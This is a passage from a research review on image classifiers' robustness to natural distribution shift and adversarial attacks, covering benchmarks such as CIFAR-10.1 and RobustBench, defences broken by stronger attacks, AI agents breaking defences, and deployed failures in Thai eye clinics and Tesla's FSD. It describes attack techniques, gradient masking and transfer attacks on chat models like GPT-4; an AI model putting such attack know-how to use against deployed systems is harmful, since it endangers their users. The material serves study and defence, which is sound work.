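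A line fitted to plain percentages predicts poorly far from the data. The CIFAR-10.1 line predicts 0% accuracy for any classifier that scores 43% on CIFAR-10, so later studies stretch the scale near 0% and 100% before fitting a line. This problem affects a result of Ilyas and colleagues, who trained two networks on images that small attacks had pushed towards a wrong class, each labelled with that class. Only brittle patterns connected these images to their labels, yet the networks scored 44% and 55% on CIFAR-10.1, where guessing gives 10%.

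The team noted that both scores are above the line, but that means little because the line was fitted to classifiers with at least 83% accuracy. The scores themselves are more interesting because they show that brittle patterns remain useful on new photographs. However, CIFAR-10.1 is a close copy of CIFAR-10 and much less varied than the test sets Gilmer and Hendrycks had asked for.

### Robustness methods on natural shifts

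Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions, both artificial and natural. Of these, 86 came from work on robustness, including adversarial training and special data augmentation. Many of the 86 did well on the artificial changes they were designed to handle, but almost none had any effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Across the networks with some special training, the correlation between effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. The correlation was −0.05 for small pixel attacks.

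Adversarial training helped on video by one measure. In these tests, a network had to classify every frame correctly in a short run of nearly identical frames, so its score depended on its worst frame. On two video collections, adversarially trained networks had average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points, but relative robustness of −8.5 and −0.7 points. They changed their answers less from frame to frame but still got fewer clips right, much as they did under random noise.

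The clearest exception is ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renderings of ImageNet classes. One adversarially trained network had effective robustness of 22.7 points and relative robustness of 5.7 points there, so it was more accurate on these images than its ordinary counterpart. This may be because a painting keeps an object's shape but changes its texture. Anyone who expects to classify drawings or sculptures therefore has some reason to consider worst-case training, even without an attacker.

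Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, and it helped only a little. The best result on ImageNetV2 came from a network trained on 300 million additional images, which reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another network trained on the same 300 million images had effective robustness of −0.2. Training on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. More images of the same kind seem to improve accuracy on both the original and new test sets without improving effective robustness, which only different kinds of images can raise.

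These results weaken the claim that work on attacks or artificial corruptions will also prepare classifiers for ordinary change, but they don't show that such work is useless. Taori and colleagues warned against using their study to argue for stopping it, because adversarial examples are a security problem in their own right.

### How far the lines extend

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from old methods such as nearest neighbours to modern networks, to see where such lines occur. On the stretched scale, CIFAR-10 accuracy explained 99.5% of the variation in accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 and 99.7% on CIFAR-10.2, a second rebuilt test set. Longer training, different settings or more CIFAR-10 images moved a model along the line but not off it. Similar lines appeared for satellite photographs from later years and, less exactly, for wildlife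 photographs from new camera locations.

This is the best evidence for putting ordinary accuracy first. Improving the ordinary test score has reliably improved performance on new photographs of roughly the same kind, with no special method needed.

Accuracy on familiar images does not always predict accuracy on new ones. Models that were all about 95% accurate on tissue samples from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% on samples from a new hospital. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, clean accuracy explained only 44% of the variation in models' accuracy. Miller and colleagues suspected that this was because the noise varied independently in every pixel, whereas pixels in real images vary together. When they used noise whose pixels varied together as they do in CIFAR-10 images, clean accuracy explained 93% of the variation.

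They also gave a theoretical reason why attacks don't follow the line. In a two-cloud problem like that of Schmidt and colleagues, suppose the shift moves the centres a distance β in a random direction that doesn't depend on the classifier. As with random noise, hardly any of that movement is towards a flat decision boundary. With 3,072 dimensions, noise of size 1 in every direction, β = 1 and a classifier with 95% accuracy, the theorem guarantees with 95% probability that accuracy after the shift is between about 94.5% and 95.5%. An attacker who knows the classifier can choose the direction that leads straight to its boundary, which lowers accuracy to 74%.

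A new test set can therefore confirm progress on ordinary accuracy without measuring worst-case robustness at all.

### Pretraining and CLIP

The most promising exception to the lines was CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on web images and their captions. CLIP can classify images zero-shot, meaning without any training on the benchmark, by comparing each image with a written description of every class. Used this way, it had unusually high effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

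Much of CLIP's robustness advantage may come from never having trained on ImageNet itself, rather than from its use of captions. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) took an image-only network trained on a large Google collection and matched its labels to ImageNet's. Without further training, it had about as much effective robustness as CLIP, though its ImageNet accuracy was about five points lower.

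Results from fine-tuning, the further training of such a network on the benchmark's own images, support this. Andreassen and colleagues measured pretrained networks after every pass through the data. Effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 rose to a peak and then faded away, while accuracy on both the old and new images kept increasing. Larger and more varied pretraining collections gave a higher peak. At the peak, the networks correctly labelled about 10% of the images that every other tested model got wrong, so they had learned something different. Several attempts to keep this advantage at high accuracy failed.

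On the CIFAR-10 sets, the gains were modest. Miller and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP was only slightly above the usual line on CIFAR-10.2. Zero-shot ImageNet networks were further above it but still did worse on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10. They had trained on neither set, so part of the drop must come from the new images being harder for current methods, and the rest from ordinary networks having adapted to CIFAR-10's style.

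Web-scale training also makes the test harder to interpret. The photographs in CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 come from the web, so web-trained models may already have seen similar pictures, as with the ImageNet-C corruptions.

### Worst-case accuracy on new images

A defence tested only on old images might protect new ones less well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, checked this with 706 models, nearly all of them adversarially trained. They attacked the models on rebuilt test sets, other natural shifts and the 15 standard corruptions. Separately, they kept the old images and used six kinds of attack that the models hadn't trained against, such as larger budgets and changes of colour. Worst-case accuracy fell by the following average amounts, in percentage points:

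| Models | New or corrupted images | Unfamiliar attacks | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit per pixel value | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on total length | 20 | 42 | 31 |
| ImageNet, limit per pixel value | 27 | 22 | 24 |

The paper's summary gives the falls in the last column as plain percentages, which a reader could easily mistake for relative falls. They are percentage points, and because most of these models start at only 40% to 70%, a fall of 18 points is much worse than a fall of 18%. The 31-point fall in the second row comes mainly from unfamiliar attacks, so it is weak evidence about new photographs.

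Li and colleagues report that the most robust models lose the most, which is true in percentage points. Averaged over both kinds of test, the top CIFAR-10 model's worst-case accuracy fell from 70.8% to 40.1%, and that of the weakest adversarially trained model they listed fell from 43.3% to 25.1%. But the proportional losses were nearly equal, at 43% and 42%. On new and corrupted images alone, the top model kept 63% of its worst-case accuracy and the weaker one kept 59%. Progress on the old benchmark has therefore carried over to the new tests roughly in proportion.

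Natural shifts again produced a nearly straight line. Averaged over four CIFAR-10 variants, including CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, it was

worst-case accuracy on new images = 0.64 × worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 − 6.3

Raising worst-case accuracy from 50% to 60% on the old images thus raises it from about 26% to 32% on the new ones. The team extended lines like this to a perfect score on the old images to predict a ceiling for current methods, which was 43% for ImageNet. That is a long extrapolation, since no ImageNet or CIFAR-10 model was close to a perfect worst-case score, and the lines for clean accuracy are straight only on a stretched scale.

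Some models did not fit the pattern. One defence lost 46 points when Gaussian noise was added before the attack, compared with an average loss of 9, and dropped from 22nd place to 57th. Another rose from 70th to 3rd because it was unusually robust to unfamiliar attacks. Two models designed to handle corruptions had clean accuracies of 83.5% and 80.4% on the shifted images, higher than almost any adversarially trained model, but their worst-case accuracy was 1% or less even on the old images.

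### Backgrounds and other misleading cues

Adversarial training might also make some natural shifts more harmful. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi argued in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) that this training encourages networks to rely on spurious features, which are cues that correlate with the label in training but don't determine it. For example, a water background is a spurious feature of a duck, while its beak is a core feature.

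Suppose a model should output 1 for an image whose core feature has value 1. If the model puts a weight of 1 on that feature, an attacker who can change the features by a total length of at most ε can move the output by ε. If three background features usually have the same value as the core feature, the model can instead put a weight of 1/4 on each of the four. The output is still 1, but the attacker has to spread the change across all four features and can move the output by only ε/2. Using the background therefore makes the model harder to attack, but it also makes the model wrong whenever the background changes.

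If the attacker can change each value by up to ε, spreading the weights does not help, because changing all four features together still moves the output by ε. A background feature with larger values does help. If its usual value is 3, a weight of 1/3 is enough to produce an output of 1, and the attacker can move the output by only ε/3.

Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with ordinary ones on five datasets. The adversarially trained networks depended more on backgrounds and less on objects, especially when their training had limited the total length of the change to each image. They also kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy than ordinary networks did on ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed at odd angles and in unusual places. On corrupted images, the share was about the same for both.

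The ObjectNet comparison is weaker evidence than the direct background tests. ObjectNet changes viewpoint and rotation as well as background, and less accurate networks often keep a smaller share of their accuracy even without adversarial training. On ImageNetV2, for instance, AlexNet kept 78% of its accuracy and the best network kept 87%.

A follow-up, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, January 2026), found conditions under which the effect reverses. Wang, Pan and Wang studied a classifier that adds up one core and one spurious feature. They varied how often the spurious feature agreed with the label in training and how easily each feature separated the two classes. They tested on data where the spurious feature agreed with the label only half the time.

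Attacks that limited the total length of the change generally lowered accuracy on the balanced data, as Moayeri and colleagues would expect. But small attacks with a limit per value could raise it when the spurious feature was only moderately reliable, or when it was very reliable but the core feature was easier to learn. When the spurious feature was very reliable and easier to learn, both kinds of attack lowered accuracy.

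That last case is the worrying one, because a green field is probably easier to recognise than a particular breed of cow. Nobody yet knows how often photographs fall into it. Wang and colleagues used artificial data and acknowledge that the ease of learning a feature is hard to measure in real images. For now, their result is a good reason to test each defence for reliance on backgrounds rather than assume that a per-pixel limit prevents it.

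### Testing both kinds of robustness together in 2026

Two studies from autumn 2026 tried to improve worst-case accuracy and also tested their networks on CIFAR-10.1. In September, Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, argued that standard attacks change images more than necessary because they treat each training image separately. For example, if an attack moves image A to A′ and image B to B′, it could sometimes have produced the same two altered images with a smaller total squared distance by moving A to B′ and B to A′.

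One of their methods lets the images in a batch exchange destinations. The other trains a second network to make all the changes, with a design (the gradient of a convex function) that rules out such waste. These are the results, with attacks on CIFAR-10 limited to a total length of 0.5:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10.1, clean | CIFAR-10.2, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
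| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.2% | 87.1% | 83.1% |
| Standard adversarial | 90.1% | 50.3% | 80.3% | 76.8% |
| Exchanged destinations | 91.4% | 54.5% | 82.2% | 78.5% |
| Second network | 91.4% | 57.7% | 82.6% | 80.1% |

The second-network method beat standard adversarial training in every column. It was 1.4 points more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 2.3 points more accurate on CIFAR-10.1. The line of Recht and colleagues predicts that same 2.3-point gain from the CIFAR-10 improvement, so there is no sign of additional effective robustness, although Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues present the CIFAR-10.1 gain as evidence of better generalisation. Ordinary training still had the highest accuracy on both new sets, and its lead over the second-network method grew from 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 to 4.6 on CIFAR-10.1.

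The September study attacked only the old images. In October, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, attacked CIFAR-10.1 as well. They started from a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and found that about two thirds of the gradient in adversarial training fell on 5% of the weights. Their method, SAFT, updates only those weights and leaves the others as pretraining set them. They compared it with updating every weight and with LoRA, which keeps the original weights and trains small added components. The attack was a 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255:

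| Weights updated | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-10.1, clean | CIFAR-10.1, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85.0% | 43.6% | 72.8% | 25.1% |
| LoRA | 79.5% | 41.6% | 66.5% | 27.1% |
| SAFT | 82.6% | 44.4% | 70.0% | 28.2% |

Full fine-tuning gave the best clean accuracy on both sets but the lowest accuracy under attack on the new images. It kept 57% of its accuracy under attack, compared with 65% for LoRA and 63% for SAFT. Full fine-tuning may erase something useful from the pretrained network that LoRA and SAFT preserve, as in the experiments of Andreassen and colleagues. But with only 2,000 test images, a two-point gap between methods could be chance, and AutoAttack would probably lower all the scores under attack.

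The new images have a larger effect on the choice between defending a classifier and leaving it undefended. Before adversarial training, the same transformer had 96.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% under attack. By Goodfellow's break-even formula, adversarial training of all its weights is worthwhile on CIFAR-10 if attackers supply more than about 20% of the images. The line predicts that the undefended network would score about 90% on CIFAR-10.1. If it still scored 0% under attack, the threshold on CIFAR-10.1 would be about 41%, because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy more on the new images and protects fewer of them.

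## The benchmark record since 2018

Ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 has been almost perfect for years. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the best published figure as 99.37% in 2019 and 99.50% from 2020 onwards. If better ordinary accuracy also produced worst-case robustness, results on CIFAR-10 should show this by now.

Networks without a defence have still scored lowest under attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of worst-case accuracy, includes one ordinarily trained network for comparison, which scores 0.0% under AutoAttack at the usual budget of 8/255. The ordinarily trained ViT-Large in PRBench did no better under attack, although it made less than a third as many errors on unattacked images. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) called robustness a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance", which fits these two networks.

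RobustBench has no entry for the 99.5% model, so the estimate that its worst-case accuracy is about zero comes from results for weaker networks. Progress can also go unmeasured when the score is 0%. If an attacker has to change pixel values by one level to fool one network and by four levels to fool another, both score 0% at a budget of eight levels, although the second is harder to fool.

There is much less evidence about chat models that read images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 correctly labelled 44.12% of 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images. They had made the images to fool a different network, so the test doesn't show what an attacker could do to GPT-4 directly. An attacker without a model's weights can still design images against a public model and hope that they fool the private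 one too. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) mentions that Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported making such images for GPT-4 and similar models.

These results provide little evidence about the image-reading models of 2025 and 2026. AutoAttack mostly relies on access to a model's weights, which companies keep private for many leading models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that companies often update such models without announcing it, so other researchers can't repeat a test on the same model.

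### The leaders on RobustBench

RobustBench was set up because, after more than 3,000 papers, it was still unclear which defences worked. It tests every entry with AutoAttack, but if someone finds a stronger attack on a particular model, it ranks that model by the lower worst-case accuracy. It excludes defences that behave randomly or solve an optimisation problem for each image, since a standard attack can badly overestimate their robustness.

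The table gives the leading CIFAR-10 entry at the end of each year, by publication date, for a budget of 8/255:

| Year | Clean accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| 2022 | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The 2018 leader is the public model of Mądry and colleagues, and the 2019 leader is a model that Carmon and colleagues trained with unlabelled images. The 2024 leader, from Bartoldson and colleagues, was still first in April 2026. In July 2026, Bunzel found no models from after 2024 on RobustBench. Researchers may have stopped finding improvements, or they may have stopped submitting new models.

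Worst-case accuracy rose by almost 30 points over the period, and the leaders' clean accuracy rose by 6.5 points. The leaders' robustness therefore improved without an increase in ordinary errors, although all of them still make far more of these errors than the best undefended model.

RobustBench has two CIFAR-10 tracks with different budgets, one for CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and one for ImageNet, but none for SVHN. Anyone who wants to follow progress on SVHN has to compare papers that used different networks and attacks.

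### What produced the gains

RobustBench lists several versions of one large network design, WideResNet-70-16, which has 267 million weights. They give a rough idea of how much the training images matter:

| Training images | Year | Clean accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 2020 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| With 1 million generated images | 2021 | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| With 100 million generated images | 2021 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
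| With 50 million images from better generators | 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

The generated images come from programs trained to produce new pictures resembling CIFAR-10's. Better images seem to have mattered more than more images, since the last row uses half as many as the row above and scores about 4.5 points higher on both measures. Training methods also changed between rows, so the images don't account for the whole improvement.

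Increasing network size also improves worst-case accuracy. In 2021, one group trained three networks with the same 100 million generated images. Worst-case accuracy was 58.5% for an 18-layer network, 63.4% for a medium-sized one and 66.1% for the largest, WideResNet-70-16. Clean accuracy rose only from 87.4% to 88.7%.

Image generators and large networks came mostly from researchers who weren't thinking about attackers. These advances improved worst-case robustness, but only when combined with adversarial training.

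### How far more of the same could go

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether larger networks and more images would eventually solve the CIFAR-10 problem. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss, a mixture of loss on clean and on attacked images. With perfect generated images, the main formula is

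loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E does not. Poor images raise both B and E. The formula gives an E of 0.48 for perfect images and 0.56 for images from one of the better generators, so even unlimited training on the generated images leaves a higher loss.

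The formulas worked well for small extrapolations. They implied that the previous record-holder had used too large a network and too few images, so Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights using the same total computation. It reached 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the older network, which had 267 million weights. With more computation, they trained the 2024 leader on 500 million images, counting repeats, as many as in 10,000 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set.

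In the long-run forecast, worst-case accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computation. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, up to a billion times as many as the leading 2024 model needed. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that 25,000 top graphics processors of the time would need 3,000 years to do this.

This forecast covers one family of networks and one training method, and it extrapolates far beyond any experiment. It is good evidence against simply scaling up, but a better training method could have a different limit.

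### What people see in the attacked images

Three members of the research team also labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network, and got about 64% right on average. If people can correctly label all 7,371 images the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

Some of the attacked images no longer showed what their labels said. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 as invalid because fewer than two of the four labellers (three people and GPT-4) gave the original label and no person gave it confidently. For 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had changed the image to show a recognisable object of the wrong class. Without the invalid images, the network's worst-case accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and people's estimated accuracy is 96.5%.

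Goodfellow defended the small perturbation budget on the grounds that an altered image keeps its label. When the attacked network is strong, this seems to be false for about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set. A perfect score at 8/255 is therefore the wrong target, though the leading network still scores about 17 points below the human estimate.

The match between the two 90% figures is weaker evidence than it looks. The attack targeted a network, not people, so 90.46% isn't a worst-case accuracy for people, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge. Their figures also imply that people misread more than a tenth of the same images before any attack, probably because many CIFAR-10 pictures are hard to make out. Perhaps a third of the ten-point shortfall from 100% is unrelated to attacks.

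### Attempts to beat the 2024 record

In June 2024 Amini and colleagues proposed MeanSparse, which modifies a trained network by replacing internal values close to their average with that average. Added to the leading network, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.7% to 75.3%, and Bunzel lists the modified network as the most robust CIFAR-10 model on that basis. But flattening these small differences also removes the gradient an attacker would follow. When the attacker computed gradients using a smooth substitute for the flattening step, accuracy fell to 73.1%, slightly below that of the unmodified network.

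MeanSparse's gains also disappeared under the better attack in two other cases. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 track, its score fell from 44.8% to 42.3%, compared with 42.7% for the original network. On another CIFAR-10 network, it fell from 72.1% to 68.9%, compared with 71.1% for the original.

In 2026, Wang reported that replacing the final layer of the 2024 leader with his distance-based one raised worst-case accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4%, measured on a quarter of the test images. His layer also blocks gradients, so he attacked it through substitutes of his own design. After MeanSparse, this gain needs a test by someone else. Clean accuracy fell by 1.8 points, so by Goodfellow's break-even formula, the change improves overall accuracy only if attackers supply more than about 44% of the images.

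### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on defences rarely report what an ordinary network would have scored. Bunzel worked this out for 186 robust models on RobustBench. He compared each with the best ordinary model on the same dataset and, where possible, with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. These are the average losses of clean accuracy in percentage points:

| Track | Models | Against the best ordinary model | Against a matched design | Exact matches only |
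|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

About half of the matches are approximate, because nobody has published an ordinary accuracy for the exact design. For WideResNet-70-16, for example, Bunzel used a smaller related network that scores 95.34% on CIFAR-10. He seems to have used that same figure on CIFAR-100 by mistake. The gap he gives for the top CIFAR-100 model implies an ordinary accuracy of exactly 95.34%, whereas the median for his matched networks on that dataset is 80.75%. The exact matches are therefore safer to use for CIFAR-100. Some of his chart captions are also wrong. One gives 64% as the upper limit on the ordinary accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models, but the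 average in his own table is 87.5%.

The averages include old and weak defences, one of which has only 44.7% clean accuracy. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models score an average of 5.9 points below the best ordinary model, about half the average gap for the whole track.

If the 99.5% model scores zero under attack, the 2024 leader is 5.8 points less accurate on clean images and 73.7 points more accurate under attack. Its overall accuracy is therefore higher when attackers supply more than about 7% of the images. Bunzel's figures for MeanSparse, 93.6% clean and 75.28% under AutoAttack, give the same threshold. In 2018, the threshold was about 20% for the model of Mądry and colleagues, compared with an ordinary network with 98.4% clean accuracy. If all errors do equal harm, worst-case research has therefore reduced the share of attacked images at which a defence is worthwhile to roughly a third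 of its 2018 level.

The top-ranked model doesn't have the lowest threshold. MixedNUTS, in sixth place, combines an ordinary network with a robust one, and its accuracy is 95.2% on clean images and 69.7% under attack. Its threshold is just under 6%. The 2024 leader has higher overall accuracy than MixedNUTS only if attackers supply more than about 27% of the images, so the top entry is not necessarily the best choice for a site with few attackers.

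### Defences that failed under better attacks

All these calculations depend on worst-case scores, and many published scores have fallen sharply under later testing. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Two defences from leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 rank near the bottom of RobustBench, both with around 90% clean accuracy and less than 0.3% accuracy under AutoAttack.

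In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini ran the code for a defence that had just appeared at a top security conference, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% clean accuracy. The attack that came with the code raised accuracy to 100% on the images tested. An attack should never raise accuracy, so Carlini reversed its direction by changing one character, and accuracy fell to 5%.

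AutoAttack catches many such mistakes, but not all. "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024, feeds a network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. It combines predictions from several layers using CrossMax, a rule that rescales the layers' scores and uses the third-highest for each label, so no single layer can determine the answer. The defence needed no adversarial training, and attacks on it produced patterns that looked like the target class, as they often do with robust networks.

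Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues trained the defence from its official code and attacked it in stages. Its clean accuracy was 88.9%.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with up to 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD against a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same, averaging gradients over the random noise | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% |

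The largest drop came from removing CrossMax while designing the attack, which suggests that CrossMax had mostly been hiding the gradient. The test used only 100 images, so the last figure could easily be off by several points, but chance can't explain a 50-point drop.

Attackers also make mistakes. The first version of this re-evaluation had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the budget, because each stage of the attack measured the limit from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. Fort found the error, and Zhang and colleagues corrected their results. They now save the attacked images and check them with a separate program.

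Scores for plain adversarial training have held up much better. For those networks, the best known accuracy on RobustBench is typically within 0.2 points of the AutoAttack figure. Most of the large corrections were to defences whose extra parts interfere with gradients. The rise from 44% to 74% is therefore probably real. A small gain from a new component is suspect until someone has tested it with an attack designed for that component.

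### Faster testing and slow progress

Independent testing is hard partly because so much of the code no longer works. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers with public code for a defence, but could run only 46 after a few hours' work on each. They used these, along with simplified teaching versions of other defences, to test whether AI agents could break them. In March 2025 the best agent broke 21% of the real defences. In a later version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30%, and several agents together broke 37%.

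Those agents are now more than a year old, and current ones would probably do better. If so, researchers could test a defence properly before publishing it, which would remove one of the main causes of wasted effort in the field.

Carlini argued in his talk that progress had stalled. In 2020, extending the trend on CIFAR-10 would have predicted about 90% worst-case accuracy by the time he spoke, but the curve had flattened. "Slowed" is more accurate, since the record rose by 22 points between 2018 and 2020 and by another 8 in the following four years. If 90% is the practical ceiling, those 8 points closed about a third of the gap that remained in 2020.

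Rando and colleagues, including Carlini, also describe a decade of slow progress, even on what they call "toy" problems such as small pixel changes. They worry that research on chat models will go worse, because nobody can define a harmful answer as precisely as a wrong label. They argue that newer chat models may be harder to attack on average, but that worst-case security has barely improved.

Yet Rando and colleagues don't conclude that researchers should abandon the toy problems. A fixed budget and a known correct label let researchers measure progress and discover when a defence has failed, and they see little hope of solving vaguer problems if the exact ones remain unsolved. This is a good argument for keeping some worst-case research on small images, but a weaker one for making it the first priority. After 2020 the same effort produced much smaller gains, and most of them relied on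 better image generators and more computation.

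## Failures and attacks in deployed systems

Benchmark designers choose how many images are foggy or attacked, so researchers have to observe systems in use, in clinics or on roads, to learn which failures are common there. Two of the best-documented failures involve no attacker.

### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and eventually cause blindness. Clinics in Thailand photograph the retina to screen for this damage. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics trying out a Google network that reads these photographs. Beede and colleagues report that nurses had previously made a first assessment, with varying skill, and sent every photograph to an eye specialist. Confirming a case could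 take up to ten weeks, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. The network was meant to answer in ten minutes, and its accuracy in the laboratory had been about 90%.

In the first six months, nurses gave the system 1,838 photographs, and it rejected 21% of them for falling below its quality threshold. Most of the clinics had no room they could darken properly. In a bright room the pupil shrinks, less light reaches the retina, and the photograph comes out dim. Nurses complained that they could read some of the rejected photographs themselves. The study's rules required patients with rejected photographs to see a specialist, often at a distant hospital.

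This is a distribution shift, but the network did not mislabel the rejected photographs. Google's designers had set the threshold high so that the system would decline to answer when it might be wrong. The bird-or-bicycle contest also let models decline without penalty, as long as they answered on enough ordinary images. In the clinics, however, each refusal meant that a patient had to travel. Slow internet connections caused further delays unrelated to the classifier.

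When the system gave an answer, it was usually right. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a larger trial in Thailand's national screening programme, analysed 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. For sight-threatening disease, the system's accuracy was 94.7%, about the same as that of the specialists who checked the images. The trial referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, but that figure includes referrals for poor eyesight and unreadable photographs as well as eye disease.

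A system can have high accuracy on the images it accepts while rejecting many others. If it accepts 79 of every 100 photographs and reads 94.7% of those correctly, it gives about 75 correct answers. This is only an illustration, because the two percentages come from different samples. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* pointed out that approval rules in the US and Europe focused mainly on accuracy and did not require better outcomes for patients, so regulators may not notice a high rejection rate.

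Some of the remedies also don't involve changing the network. When primary-care clinics in the Temple University health system in the US had trouble taking usable retinal photographs, people interviewed by The Hospitalist suggested better staff training and robotic cameras. Training the network on dim photographs might help too. Protecting it against tiny, deliberately chosen pixel changes would not help when a patient is photographed in a bright room.

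### Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must supervise it and take over when necessary. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. NHTSA reported that in one of these crashes the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

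By March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes, including the fatal one. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concluded that FSD had failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or had warned the driver only just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million cars and added six more recent incidents for study.

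Several things have to go wrong before a crash like this. Glare or dust spoils the camera image, and the software misses the car ahead, which is a perception error. A separate program, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, should then detect that the cameras are impaired, the car should alert the driver, and the driver should brake. The defect NHTSA alleges is the failure to detect the poor visibility and warn the driver in time. Corruption benchmarks measure how often a network is right in fog, but not whether a car can detect that its cameras are impaired.

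In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026), NHTSA asked Tesla how many of the training images for the detection program showed fog, glare or dust, which is a question about distribution shift. It also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA then asked about public statements that might lead drivers to expect too much, such as a Tesla post claiming that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". According to NHTSA, drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system was impaired or that they had to step in.

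The agency also wants to know what Tesla did to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and what it gave up to do so. A detector that reacts less often to glare annoys drivers less but may fail to warn them. Tesla's system seems to have reacted too rarely, the opposite of the problem in Thailand, where Google's threshold was strict enough to reject readable photographs. Tesla's analysis suggests that an updated version might have affected only three of the nine crashes.

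An engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA either seeks a recall or closes the case, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026). In August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 questions, including the one about the details of each crash. By early December 2026, NHTSA had not announced a recall or a closure.

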